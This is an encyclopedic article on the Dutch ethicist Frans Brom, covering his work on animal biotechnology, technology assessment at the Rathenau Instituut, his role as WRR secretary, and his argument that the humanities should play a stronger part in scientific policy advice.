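# Frans Brom on technology assessment and Dutch policy advice on AI

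## Frans Brom's career and the two institutions he worked for

Frans Brom (born 1963) is a Dutch ethicist who has worked since 2007 for public bodies that advise politicians. Until 2015 he led technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut, a public institute in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society. He then became secretary and director of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials), an independent body that advises government and parliament on long-term questions. He has written about the purpose of technology assessment and about how much scientific advice can settle in a political dispute. During his time at the WRR, it has also published reports on big data (2016) and artificial intelligence (2021). The AI report lists him as the council's secretary, not as an author.

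### Career

Brom came to technology through his work on animals. According to the WRR's short biography of him, he studied ethics at Amsterdam's Catholic Theological University, with a long minor in legal philosophy at the Free University in the same city. From 1991 to 2007 he taught and researched ethics at Utrecht University, where he received a doctorate in 1997 for a thesis on animal biotechnology as a moral problem. Its Dutch title, *Onherstelbaar verbeterd*, means "irreparably improved", a play on the phrase for damage beyond repair. From 2004 to 2009 he was also professor of ethics of life sciences at Wageningen, the Dutch agricultural university.

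His papers from these years, listed in the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, deal mostly with food and farm animals. In several of them he starts from an official account of a problem and looks for what it leaves out. After a run of food scandals, governments and companies treated the loss of public trust as a lack of information about risks. In a co-written 2006 paper, Brom argued that information was not enough and that the food sector should ask whether it deserved to be trusted. A 2009 paper with Franck Meijboom, Nina Cohen and Elsbeth Stassen is about the culling of animals during disease outbreaks. European policy seemed to justify culling on the principle that the state may limit a farmer's freedom to prevent harm to others. Brom and his co-authors answered that in a real outbreak several parties each expect harm from the others, so the government has to weigh conflicting claims,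 which it cannot do with that principle alone.

Brom also sat on the board of COGEM, the commission that advises the Dutch government on genetic modification, and chaired both the Dutch society for bioethics and a research ethics advisory group at the consumer goods company Unilever, according to a later version of the WRR biography.

In 2007 he moved to the Rathenau Instituut as head of technology assessment, and from 2010 he combined that job with a chair at Utrecht in the ethics of technology assessment. The Crown then appointed him to the WRR by Royal Decree. According to the WRR's announcement, he started on 15 August 2015, succeeding Wendy Asbeek Brusse. Since May 2017 he has also held a part-time chair at Utrecht in the normative side of scientific policy advice, according to the WRR's *Professorship for Frans Brom* (2017).

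### "Brave New Birds"

One early paper gives a good idea of how Brom works as an ethicist. He wrote "Brave New Birds" with Bernice Bovenkerk and Babs van den Bergh for the *Hastings Center Report*, an American bioethics journal, in 2002. The paper opens with a thought experiment about whether anything would be wrong with getting eggs from "quasi-chickens", genetically engineered lumps of living chicken flesh that do nothing but lay.

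The usual complaint about egg farming is that hens suffer, but these lumps would not. *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat*, a later paper that discusses the case, describes the imagined birds as chickens engineered to have no brains, and so no capacity for suffering. If welfare were all that mattered, using them would be an improvement on keeping hens. Many people still feel that something is wrong, and the puzzle is whether they can give a reason for the feeling.

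Some animal ethicists offer "integrity" as the reason. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* quotes the standard definition, by the ethicists Rutgers and Heeger. An animal has integrity when it is whole and intact, keeps the balance proper to its species, and can sustain itself in an environment that suits the species. A dog with a docked tail is no longer intact. A Belgian Blue cow, a breed so heavily muscled that it often cannot give birth naturally, cannot sustain itself. Integrity looks promising here because the egg-laying lump fails all three requirements even though it feels nothing.

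The notion of integrity has a weakness, though. People speak of a violation when an owner has a dog's tail removed for looks, but not when a vet removes it for medical reasons, even though the dog loses its tail either way. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* concludes that integrity is a moral norm that only looks like a biological one, since the verdict depends on the intention behind the cut. This matters for the argument about the chickens, because integrity can't supply a neutral fact about animals from which the wrongness of the lumps would follow. Deciding what counts as a violation already requires a moral judgement. A later research project, the University of Exeter's *The Integrity of Living Beings as a Normative Concept*, started from the problem that it was unclear whether the word describes animals, prescribes how to treat them, or does both.

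Another difficulty is that the lump was never a whole bird, so no individual hen has lost anything. A defender of integrity has to appeal to what chickens as a species ought to be like, and then it is hard to say who has been wronged.

Brom and his co-authors took a position in between. They write in their abstract that integrity "isn't everything its proponents want it to be", but that it contains enough to make reasoned argument possible. *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat* cites them simply as objectors to the brainless chickens, which is a firmer position than their abstract supports. I think most readers will find their modest claim sensible. The concept will not prove the intuition right, but it gives people who disagree specific questions to argue about, such as what the animal can no longer do and for whose benefit.

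The definition has stayed in use. *Near and Dear?*, a paper on animals very distant from humans, adapts it to cover all species, partly because the definition requires no knowledge of what an animal feels.

### The Rathenau Instituut

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions and debate. Someone assessing a care robot asks whether it works, as an engineer would, but also what it would change for patients and nurses and whether existing law is adequate for it.

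The Dutch education ministry founded the Rathenau Instituut for this kind of work in 1986, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences administers it. *Das niederländische Rathenau Instituut* (2012), a portrait in TAB-Brief, the newsletter of the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes the institute midway through Brom's years there. It then had about 50 staff and roughly €5 million a year. One of its two main tasks was to contribute to public debate and political opinion-forming on science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal sides. This work served both chambers of the Dutch parliament in particular, along with the European Parliament, and the institute reached the wider public through the media. Its other main task was to study how the science system functions.

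Every two years the institute drew up a work programme. It consulted an advisory panel from universities, business, politics and journalism. Its board then chose topics that involved a new technology or scientific development, were politically or socially relevant, and were already under discussion or soon would be. Parliament gave its opinion before the programme became final. The programme for 2011 and 2012 included geoengineering, synthetic biology and medical robots in the home, as well as animal husbandry and cloning, which Brom already knew about.

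Researchers chose the methods for each project, including interviews, surveys, data analysis, focus groups and citizens' forums. They briefed politicians and appeared at hearings, and the institute experimented with plays, games and television documentaries. According to TAB-Brief, the documentary *Baby for Sale* led the cabinet to adopt an official position on its subject, but TAB-Brief is a sister organisation's newsletter and is likely to describe such successes favourably. The institute has kept its two-year cycle, and *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, published by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists "Digital Society" among the themes for 2021 and 2022.

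### The WRR

The WRR has a wider remit and may study any area of government policy, technological or otherwise. It reports more narrowly, sending its formal reports to the government through the prime minister. It began in provisional form in 1972, and an Act of 1976 made it permanent. Under that Act, Staatsblad's *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), the council must provide scientifically grounded information on developments that may affect society in the long run. It must also point out contradictions and likely bottlenecks in good time, define the problems behind major policy questions, and set out alternatives.

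The state pays the WRR's whole budget, but according to the council's *Independent position*, it decides its own work programme and the content of its publications without asking permission. It discusses a new programme with the prime minister before settling it. The government may also request advice, and the council usually agrees, although it is not obliged to.

The WRR's *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2022) gives the fullest account of how a report comes about. It is a self-study for the committee that evaluates the council every five years. Ideas for topics come from conversations with politicians, officials, academics and others, from social trends, and from cabinet requests. The council chooses among them, then forms a project group chaired by a council member and coordinated by a member of the research staff, often with a second council member. The group normally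 meets every week. A project lasts one to three years and involves reading, interviews and meetings with experts and people in the field.

The research staff discuss the project groups' drafts the day before each fortnightly council meeting, and the council then discusses them itself. Council members who work on a project join the staff discussion, and staff join the council's. The WRR regards this partly as quality control and partly as a way to ensure that the whole council stands behind the advice. The cabinet sees each finished report before publication. The 1976 Act requires ministers to take note of the text but gives them no right to approve it. The cabinet always responds to full advisory reports, but not necessarily to the council's shorter policy briefs, exploratory studies and background papers.

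The WRR's council members are professors whom the Crown appoints for five years, with one possible reappointment. The chair works full-time, and under the Act the others work at least two days a week. Council members do a good share of the writing. In WRR's *Organization*, the council calls itself a "writing council", whose members chair the project teams and are collectively responsible for the work. The research staff, who had 18 full-time posts in 2022, investigate and write alongside them.

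The secretary belongs to neither group. The Crown appoints him separately, and under the Act he leads the office that assists the council. As director, he is responsible for the research staff, communications and support. He also sits on the management board of the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, which handles the WRR's housing, personnel, finances and IT. This is a slightly odd position for a senior figure in an independent council, although the ministry's role is administrative and the law leaves the content of reports to the council.

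As secretary of the WRR, Brom meets every week with the chair, the head of communications and an organisational adviser in what the WRR calls the presidium. They prepare council meetings and discuss the progress and substance of projects, so Brom has had regular opportunities to influence what the council writes. Readers cannot tell from a published report how far he used them, because the council members adopt it and answer for it jointly.

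A WRR report represents the council's position, so a sentence in it is evidence of what the council was prepared to defend. Attributing that sentence to Brom as well requires more than his post as director, such as a text under his own name or a record of his part in the project.

He appears to still hold that post. The WRR's *Office* listing and *staff members* page both name him as council secretary and director of the office, and no news of a successor had appeared by early December 2026. The WRR's chair, Corien Prins, leaves in January 2027 after ten years, and Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance in Rotterdam, takes over on 1 February. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken announced this on 30 October in *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026), which concerned only the chair.

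## Technology assessment as analysis and as democratic practice

In 2012, while Brom led technology assessment (TA) at the Rathenau Instituut, he and his colleague Rinie van Est published an entry about the purpose of their work in the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Applied Ethics*, titled "Technology Assessment: Analytic and Democratic Practice". Later authors have reported parts of its argument, mostly in a sentence or two each.

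Technology assessment (TA) has to produce research reliable enough for decision-makers to use, and as a democratic practice it also addresses who takes part in decisions about technology. In *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, Delvenne and Parotte of the University of Liège quote a line they date to 2010, in which van Est and Brom describe the history of TA as a series of attempts to "address the democratic deficits of the modern practice of managing technology". On that view, accurate forecasts are not enough if a few officials and engineers still make the decisions alone.

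Brom made the same pairing in an April 2012 talk in Washington at the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. The talk, listed among his activities on Utrecht University's page *Prof. dr. Frans Brom*, was called "Trustworthy & controversial: TA as analytic and democratic process". The two aims can conflict because politicians tend to trust an adviser who stays out of political fights, but an institute that wants a public debate about a contested technology has to enter one. Brom also co-wrote *Risk and technology assessment* (2012), a chapter in the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, in the part on risk in society.

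### From Congress to the public

The US Congress set up the first TA institution, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 to give members unbiased information about matters such as the social and political effects of new technologies. Citing the 2012 entry, van Est, Nentwich and colleagues (2016) write in *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* that the office was also a way to correct an imbalance of power between Congress and the executive. Expert analysis therefore had a democratic purpose from the start, because it helped strengthen elected representatives in relation to the executive. Congress closed the office in 1995 (*Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Issues in Science and Technology).

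Several European countries founded similar bodies in the 1980s. Their work is called parliamentary TA because it includes informing a parliament. In Denmark and the Netherlands, disputes over technology had also divided the public from both government and parliament, and informing parliament alone could not settle them. Both countries made public education and debate part of these bodies' work. They were early to try participatory TA, in which citizens or interested parties take part in the judgement. One widely copied method is the consensus conference, where a panel of lay people questions experts and then writes its own conclusions.

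Feminist, environmental, pacifist, anti-nuclear and patients' movements also demanded that citizens have a say in all decisions affecting them personally, according to van Est and Brom, as cited in *Making the invisible visible* (Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden, 2019). *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* describes the European institutes of the 1980s and 1990s as a "second wave" of TA that involved stakeholders and the public more. Van Est and Brom also found TA outside parliaments, in academic projects on the ethical, legal and social aspects of new science. These projects tried out ways to assess a technology while scientists were still developing it.

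Van Est and colleagues write that politicians became more interested in participation during the 1990s because they faced difficult decisions based on uncertain evidence. They hoped that public deliberation would make their decisions legitimate. This optimism faded around 2000, and TA institutes had to show that citizens' panels and stakeholder dialogues had any effect on policy. A European project then produced what became the standard definition, in which TA is "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that contributes to public and political opinion. This definition includes both the analysis and the democratic practice in van Est and Brom's title.

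Lucivero and colleagues distinguish two reasons for favouring participation. Some people expect it to produce better policy, for instance because citizens notice effects that experts overlook. Others think that people are entitled to a say whether or not the policy improves. When money is short, an institute that holds the first view should drop a citizens' panel that has no effect on policy, while one that holds the second has a reason to keep it.

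The entitlement view has its own theorists. In *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte cite a 2012 source for the claim that TA practitioners often trace their methods to Jürgen Habermas and Benjamin Barber. Habermas, a German philosopher, described an ideal discussion in which participants treat each other as equals, question their own assumptions and let the better argument win. Barber, an American political theorist, contrasted "thin" representative democracy with "strong" democracy, in which citizens govern themselves in at least some matters. He thought that people find common purposes by governing together, so polling their existing preferences is no substitute.

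Under the older, representative model, an assessor succeeds once members of parliament have a sound report. Habermas and Barber set a higher standard, under which it also matters whether the people affected could join the discussion on fair terms.

### An ethical tool at work

Brom had worked on the practical side of this before he moved to The Hague. In a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*, he and Volkert Beekman presented "ethical tools" for systematic public deliberation about agricultural biotechnology. The tools came from the European project Ethical Bio-TA Tools. Lucivero and colleagues credit the project's toolbox with broadening TA to include moral issues by exploring stakeholders' hopes, identifying their core values and analysing their arguments.

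One tool in that box was the ethical matrix, which the British bioethicist Ben Mepham had devised in the 1990s. It is a table with a row for each affected group and a column for each of three principles, namely wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Suppose that a committee has to advise on a salmon engineered to grow faster. It might begin with these questions:

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
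| Fish farmers | Will their income rise? | Can they still choose ordinary salmon? | Can small farms afford the new fish? |
| Consumers | Is the fish safe to eat? | Can they recognise and avoid it? | Will poorer households benefit? |
| Farmed salmon | Does fast growth cause deformities? | Can the fish behave normally? | Do farmers treat them only as a means? |
| Wild fish and rivers | What happens if farmed fish escape? | Do wild populations stay distinct? | Does the harm fall on later generations? |

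The committee next gathers evidence for each cell, and its members judge whether the salmon would respect or infringe the principle in that cell. Suppose the fish is safe and profitable and shops can label it, but many of the animals grow up deformed. A label would address the concern about consumers' autonomy but would not help the fish. A member who cares mainly about consumers could then accept the labelled salmon, while one who puts animal welfare first would still reject it.

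The matrix does not add up its cells, so the committee ends with a description of its disagreement. It can tell the minister that everyone accepts the evidence on deformities but that they disagree about how to weigh this suffering against cheaper food. This result is modest but useful, and it resembles what Brom and his co-authors hoped to get from the notion of animal integrity in 2002. The method is weakest at the first step, because whoever draws up the table decides which groups appear in it. If the row for farmed salmon is missing, the main objection is left out before anyone has discussed it.

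### The Rathenau Instituut and the internet

At the Rathenau Instituut, Brom's department also applied TA to digital technology. The institute's *Werkprogramma 2011-2012* (2010), a draft of its two-year programme, includes a theme called "Digital modification of our world view". The previous programme had dealt with who may see what about whom, while the new theme was about what internet users get to see, who influences it and how it affects them.

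The institute used software to explain the problem. Code makes some actions possible and others impossible, so it can hide or steer information. Google's PageRank at first put the most-cited websites at the top, but according to the programme, commercial interests were affecting the order by 2010. Social networks and dating sites seemed to leave users in control, while commercial interests invisibly steered their profiles and contacts.

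The institute planned three studies. The first was on citizens and politics, including whether the internet fragments public opinion and how online voting guides translate party positions into code. The second was on how social networks build profiles and suggest contacts. The third was on technology that recognises emotions or steers behaviour without the person noticing. According to the programme, software for reading facial expressions was already in use in job interviews. These are recognisable as questions about AI systems, although the programme describes them in terms of the internet, software and algorithms.

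The programme is an institutional document and, as with the WRR's reports, Brom's post alone does not make him its author. The board's chairman, Wim van Velzen, wrote the foreword. The board also included Corien Prins, who later became chair of the WRR.

The main product was a book edited by people other than Brom, *Voorgeprogrammeerd* ("Pre-programmed"; van 't Hof, Timmer and van Est, 2012), which examined how the internet guides people's lives. In a bulletin summarising the study, also called *Voorgeprogrammeerd* (2012), the Rathenau Instituut argued that new privacy policies at Google and Facebook threatened users' freedom of choice even more than their privacy. It recommended encouraging users to be more critical and making alternative services more available. Jelte Timmer, one of the book's editors, also lectured on the project. In an announcement titled *Pre-programmed*, the Dutch engineers'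 association KIVI asked when pre-programmed choices are convenient and when they force people into something. The title page of the institute's later report on technology close to the body, *Intieme technologie* (van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues), shows that it was mainly van Est's work.

Brom discussed the subject on the consumer television programme *Kassa* in May 2012. The Rathenau Instituut's *Annual report 2012* quotes him calling the internet a window on the world and adding that "the glass in that window is not always transparent". He said people often do not know what they are not seeing. *Kassa* then invited viewers to send in remarkable search results. This involved the public in a small way, although collecting examples was much less than the discussion Habermas had in mind. The window image was probably not Brom's invention, or not his alone, since the draft work programme had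 already used it in 2010.

In March 2013 he gave a talk in Prague on "The precoded web and the way it shapes our behaviour". The title closely resembles that of the book, so he probably drew on its findings, but the conference proceedings, *Technology Assessment and Policy Areas of Great Transitions*, edited by Michalek, Hebáková and colleagues (2014), contain no paper by him on the subject. That November he spoke in Rotterdam on the ethics of learning analytics, the use of data about students to follow and improve their learning. Utrecht University lists only the title, date and venue of each talk, not what he said. The talks are evidence of his interests in 2013, but his remark on *Kassa* is better evidence of his opinion.

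### Hidden value judgements

The missing row in the matrix is a small example of what critics call TA's "normative deficit", which is that it makes value judgements without admitting or defending them. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who heads both the TA institute in Karlsruhe and the TA office of the German parliament, made this complaint in 1999. In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (2026), a long interview, Grunwald and Frigo recall that he thought ethicists knew too little about how technologies develop and how governments decide on them. TA researchers, in his view, knew a good deal about both but relied on descriptive social science, which cannot establish what a government ought to do.

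Technology assessment could not leave values out. The German office's statutes barred it from making recommendations, so it offered parliament alternative options. Its researchers still had to choose their terms and distinctions, and Grunwald argued that such choices already contain value judgements.

Lucivero and colleagues find hidden values both in the practice as a whole, which assumes that wider participation leads to better outcomes, and in individual projects, where organisers choose whom to invite and which effects to count. Organisers often ask citizens about values and leave the facts to experts, without inviting citizens to question how the experts selected those facts. Developers have, for example, dismissed or played down citizens' worries about whether new foods are natural, partly because such worries are hard to measure.

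Van Est and Brom largely avoid the first charge, since they put the democratic aim in their title. The second is harder to answer, as the institute's internet project shows. Its bulletin presented the problem as a loss of individual choice, which fits remedies such as critical users and rival services. A reader more worried about the fragmentation of political debate, which was also in the work programme, might have wanted rules on what platforms show to everyone. Both concerns are reasonable starting points, but choosing between them is a value judgement that needs a defence.

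Brom's Utrecht chair, in the ethics of technology assessment, combined two fields that Grunwald had found far apart. By 2026 Grunwald thought the fields had largely been reconciled. Grunwald and Frigo report wide agreement that TA cannot avoid normative questions and should deal with them openly. Grunwald describes a new division of labour in which ethicists show what follows if one accepts certain principles. Social scientists find out which values people hold, without assuming that popular views are right. Participants help to work out which norms should apply, and everyone has to make the reasoning visible.

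He still wants TA to be an "honest broker" that sets out several options and leaves the choice to politicians and the public. He does not think this makes TA powerless. If a minister says there is no alternative, an assessor who describes one has changed the debate without campaigning for anything.

This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, at least in principle. But it comes from one of the field's most senior figures, and agreement that values should be explicit does not mean that every report states them. As recently as 2019, Lucivero and colleagues wrote that practitioners did not often acknowledge the normative character of their work. They asked practitioners to show how participants negotiate the terms of a discussion, and to open those terms to debate.

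### Parliament and conflict

Delvenne and Parotte object to the theories of democracy behind participatory TA. They cite van Est and Brom on the influence of Habermas and Barber, but their criticism is of the TA community as a whole. They point out that Habermas and Barber largely developed their ideas in opposition to representative institutions, or at least without giving them a leading role. Barber wrote that representation takes away people's responsibility for their own values. These ideas are an odd foundation for parliamentary TA, whose first readers are elected representatives.

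Delvenne and Parotte also think the search for consensus hides conflict. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that some conflicts over values have no rational solution, and that a healthy democracy lets people fight them out as legitimate adversaries. Noortje Marres, who studies public involvement in technology, argues that a public forms around a particular issue when existing institutions fail to deal with it. An institute that recruits a balanced panel may therefore miss the people who care most. Delvenne and Parotte suggest contacting local protest movements, such as the campaign against the Hambach open-cast mine in Germany. They would combine these ideas with deliberation rather than abandon it.

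Experience supports part of their case. Most citizens decline invitations to participatory exercises, and politicians can ignore the results without giving reasons. Most parliamentary TA offices have since replaced the older methods with quicker and cheaper ones that are less connected to any democratic ideal.

The charge of neglecting parliament applies less to van Est and Brom, because their history begins with an attempt to strengthen representative democracy. Van Est and colleagues later compared the European institutes and found that parliament was still an essential base for most of them, with government, science and society involved to different degrees. Participation had been added to the older task of strengthening representative democracy without replacing it. *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (van Est, 2019) treats deliberation as only one of four things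 that democratic policymaking depends on, along with the exercise of power, scientific inquiry and participation.

The point about conflict is stronger, but it affects some methods more than others. In a consensus conference, the panel is asked to agree as far as it can. The ethical matrix still works if nobody changes their mind, because a precise account of a disagreement is useful.

Grunwald defends deliberation more directly. He accepts that interests and lobbying strongly influence disputes over technology, and that some people will find his trust in argument too idealistic, but he maintains that arguments sometimes change what happens. Grunwald and Frigo also list questions that Grunwald considers open, including how to reach a legitimate decision when a conflict cannot be resolved, which Mouffe sees as the normal condition of politics.

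## What scientific advice can and cannot settle

According to Utrecht University, where Brom holds a chair, he studies how the "rationalities" (ways of reasoning) of science, policy and politics interact, how pluralist democracies organise scientific advice, and what it means to be an adviser by profession. When a government considers closing a polluting factory, for example, a toxicologist wants to know whether the emissions make people ill, an official needs a measure that will hold up in court, and a minister needs a majority in parliament. They can all reason well and still disagree about what to do.

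The three ways of reasoning easily get mixed up. Alyt Damstra of the WRR gives the coronavirus pandemic as the textbook example. The Dutch government referred so constantly to its Outbreak Management Team that the experts seemed to be making policy, while political considerations became less visible. Cuppen and van Est (2026) report in *Op herontdekkingstocht* her view that advisory councils must keep balancing involvement and distance, because otherwise science takes over politics and itself becomes political.

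Brom had addressed this problem before the pandemic, in a 2019 article for the journal *Palgrave Communications*. He argued, roughly, that governments get their scientific advice mostly from natural scientists, and that natural science has limitations that more natural science cannot remove. In his view, the humanities could help because they study the history and culture in which policy problems arise, but they seldom take part because they have almost no institutions for doing so. He concluded that societies that want better advice should create such institutions.

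The premise about natural scientists comes from Brom's experience among science advisers, who began to organise internationally in the 2010s. Many had seen the public doubt well-established findings, above all on climate change. No finding is certain, so opponents of climate policy can always exploit the remaining doubt. Scientific leaders responded by strengthening their consensus and communicating it more forcefully. Brom's example is a 2015 declaration by the World Science Forum, which he finds "slightly pompous". It moves directly from the consensus on warming to the need for more scientific advice. He thinks this skips a step, since facts about the climate do not settle which habits people should give up or how they should share the costs. The advisers' international network later called the humanities "crucial", and Brom saw an opportunity for those disciplines.

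### Limits, boundaries and bounds

Brom separates three kinds of limitation to work out what the humanities could add. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Makkreel, who developed it from Kant.

*Actual limits* are gaps in what a field knows so far. The usual response is more research. Brom accepts this but wants advisers to check first whether the research addresses the question that the policy problem raises. Advisers also have to help politicians decide under uncertainty, because no amount of research will remove all of it.

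*Disciplinary boundaries* are the limits of what a field's methods can discover. Toxicologists can measure a residue in meat, but their methods cannot explain why people find the meat repugnant. Scientists have trouble seeing these limits from within their own field, since its methods give little sign of what they miss. The adviser has to bring in other disciplines and accept that they work by different rules. Brom quotes the climate scholar Mike Hulme, who warned against using the humanities merely to translate scientific findings for the public.

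*Necessary bounds* distinguishes scientific advice from political decisions. Brom cites Peter Gluckman, then New Zealand's chief science adviser, who said that advice is a rigorous analysis of what is and is not known, while policy also depends on factors such as budgets and public opinion. Beyond that analysis, advisers should leave the choice to people whom voters can hold to account. The WRR and two other advisory bodies took a similar position in a 2021 essay on crises. ESAF's *New WRR publication* summarises the essay as saying that science, advice and decision-making should remain separate responsibilities, especially in a prolonged crisis.

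The distinction is useful because confusing the two leads to different mistakes, depending on which is taken for the other. A minister who takes a necessary bound for an actual limit will order another study when the decision is already hers to make. If an adviser takes an actual limit for a necessary bound, parliament will be left to vote on a question that research could answer.

### Chlorine-washed chicken

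American processors rinse chicken carcasses in chlorinated water to kill bacteria, and the European Union refuses the meat. Brom uses the dispute to show how a question changes before it reaches experts. It begins as a cultural question about what is fit to eat. Governments turn it into a policy problem about food standards, which then becomes a technical question about risk under trade rules. Scientists can answer the technical question, but according to Brom, the dispute is driven mainly by Europeans' objection to a "chemical attitude" to food rather than by safety.

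In food safety policy, regulators may still consider such objections as "other legitimate factors" alongside the risk assessment. There is no definitive list of these factors, but candidates include animal welfare, environmental effects, economic interests and consumer acceptance. The United States and the EU disagree strongly about whether they should count, and whether they belong in the assessment of a risk or in the later decision about how to manage it. Brom thinks the term is vague because of this disagreement rather than careless drafting.

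Europe can have its objection considered by presenting it as a lack of consumer acceptance. But this turns a view about how people ought to treat food into a fact about what shoppers will buy, which a good advertising campaign might change. A government that only wants to protect its own farmers could also use the open list. Brom does not offer the test an adviser would need to tell a food culture from a trade barrier.

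Some issues cannot be translated at all. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called these "wicked problems". Unlike tame problems, which can be defined, separated from others and solved, wicked problems involve people who want different things and disagree about what the problem is, so a planner has no fixed goal. Brom concludes that rational policymaking has its own limits, and that advisers should expect society to react in unpredictable ways.

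### Five tasks for the humanities

Brom says the humanities' main contribution is "recontextualizing decontextualized science advice", or putting scientific findings back into the history and culture of the issue they are meant to help with. He divides this work into five tasks. The questions about chicken below are illustrations and do not come from his article.

- Study the social and historical context of the issue. When did Europeans begin to distrust chemical treatment of food, and why?
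- Trace how its meaning changes when it becomes a policy problem. What disappears when "fit to eat" becomes "meets the standard"?
- Examine how the policy problem becomes a scientific question. Who decided that the question was about residues and bacteria, and left out how farmers keep the birds?
- Look at the difficulties of turning findings back into advice. Does "no significant risk" mean that a country must accept the product?
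- Analyse the rhetorical role of the advice in public debate. Does a minister cite the risk assessment to inform the discussion or to end it?

This list is demanding, and little of it resembles the usual invitation to humanities scholars to add some ethics or help with communication. Some of the work also comes before anyone has settled the research question.

### Why they are missing, and what Brom proposes

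Brom (2020) retold the argument in *For the humanities to play a stronger role in public policy making*, written for a London School of Economics blog. In both versions he traces the absence of the humanities to academic individualism.

The ideological explanation is that many scholars see unmasking power as their public task. To them, advising a government means serving power under cover of science, so they take part in politics individually, as citizens, public intellectuals or activists. Brom fears that this creates an image of left-wing academics who pass off their opinions as scholarship.

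The practical explanation is that a historian who wants to advise has almost no institution to do it through. The Netherlands has more than 25 public institutes that do research for policy, but very few such institutes anywhere specialise in the humanities. Funders ask about social relevance project by project, which produces what Brom calls a hotchpotch of small initiatives. Researchers do not learn how to work with a ministry by writing a paragraph on relevance in a grant application.

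He therefore proposes institutes of applied humanities, where scholars would combine research in their own subject with services to policymakers and work with other disciplines over a long period. He argues that the skills this requires come only with practice. His colleague Corien Prins, the WRR's chair, has since made a similar point in *Met Wetenschap bijdragen aan Beleid* (2024), telling a Leiden audience that academics cannot contribute to policy as a sideline to teaching and research. She said the same of officials and the lawyers who draft legislation.

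### How well the argument holds up

The diagnosis is the weakest part of Brom's argument. He calls it a hypothesis, and the blog version shows that he drew it from discussions with colleagues. Such discussions are a reasonable source of ideas, but they cannot show how common the attitude is or whether it keeps anyone out of advisory work.

A rival explanation is that the people who commission research do not want what the humanities offer. In *Recommendations and Measures to Maximise IDR Impact on Society*, Sessa and Galvini (2021) report that partners from the social sciences and humanities together received 7% of the annual budget of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, in 2016, 8.5% in 2017 and 8% in 2018. Even on topics that the European Commission had marked as suitable for them, their share was only 20 to 23%, and most of it went to fields such as economics, business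 and law. A federation of European academies blamed the Commission's technocratic attitude and off-putting language. These figures cover research funding, so they do not directly measure who advises governments. But if ministries behave like the Commission, a new institute will change little unless it also has a say in which questions are asked.

Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, objects to this dependence on other people's questions. In *against using the humanities instrumentally*, he imagines a world where the humanities have the money and ask computer scientists to fix the WiFi in their building. He complains that scientists now treat humanities scholars in much the same way, consulting them on ethics or communication after setting the agenda. Levine wants humanities scholars to keep working on such projects, as he enjoys doing himself, and to engage the public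 in a two-way conversation that can change the agenda.

On paper, Brom's proposal withstands this objection, because three of his five tasks involve questioning how the problem arose and who framed it. An actual institute might find such questioning harder. If a ministry pays for a report on how to make a policy acceptable, researchers who reply that it has misunderstood the problem may not get the next commission. The WRR has a legal right to choose its own topics. An institute of applied humanities would need similar protection, but Brom does not explain in his article how the institute would get it.

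Brom is less fair to the scholars who want to expose power. He grants that critical analysis of scientific advice is valuable, but says it must lead to something constructive to become a dialogue with other disciplines. Yet showing that a minister has used a risk assessment to shut down a debate can be useful even if the critic has no alternative policy. It is also very close to Brom's own fifth task, so some of the scholars he regards as unwilling to help may already be doing part of the job from outside.

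Many philosophers of science now think that research requires value judgements, whereas Gluckman's distinction suggests that values enter only after the scientists have finished. Badano, in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, concludes that scientific advisers have a duty to follow "public reason", which means giving reasons that other citizens could accept. Political philosophers usually apply this standard to officials. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that advisers need values to decide which questions and evidence matter, but that the choice of values belongs to society. He proposes that advisers state these values as separate premises. In the chicken case, a committee could report one conclusion for a government that cares only about illness and another for a government that also cares about farming methods.

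Brom can accept all this, since he already holds, in his account of translation, that forming the scientific question involves value judgements. But it means that the boundary lies between advisers who disclose their assumptions and politicians who have the authority to choose between those assumptions, rather than between neutral experts and politicians with values.

### Reception and practice

SHAPE-ID, an EU-funded project on interdisciplinary research, welcomed the proposal. In their report for the project, Sessa and Galvini made Brom's "applied humanities" one of the main pillars of their model of how research benefits society. They drew on six workshops held in 2019 and 2020, where participants recommended the humanities for their attention to local context and their longer view of problems. Some proposed a "predictive humanities" to help with foresight. This is evidence that the idea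 appealed to people who already wanted a larger role for the humanities, but it does not test the idea. Sessa and Galvini say that their model describes advice as they think it should be. One reader of Brom's blog post, who recommended a chemistry A level instead, was less impressed.

The external evaluation of the WRR for 2017 to 2022 provides better evidence on how strategic advice fares. The WRR commissioned it and chose the committee, which interviewed 40 people, 24 of them from outside the organisation. In *Ruimte voor bezinning*, Subramaniam, Denktaş and colleagues (2023) were mostly positive about the WRR. They found its reports authoritative and well argued, and interviewees still cited some that were many years old. But the reports' immediate effect on cabinet policy was often small, because Dutch coalition parties fix much of their policy when they form a government. One exception,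 a report on sustainable healthcare, appeared just before the 2021 coalition talks and influenced them directly.

The committee thought that the WRR's greatest challenge might lie with its readers. Ministries were short of staff, people changed jobs quickly, and short-term concerns dominated. One interviewee asked who was still there to listen. Institutes of applied humanities would produce more advice, but that does little to help officials who have no time to read it. They might even make the problem worse, because an account of an issue's history takes longer to absorb than a risk estimate. Some interviewees already wanted "bite-sized chunks" that they could put straight into policy, though others thought the WRR should not provide them.

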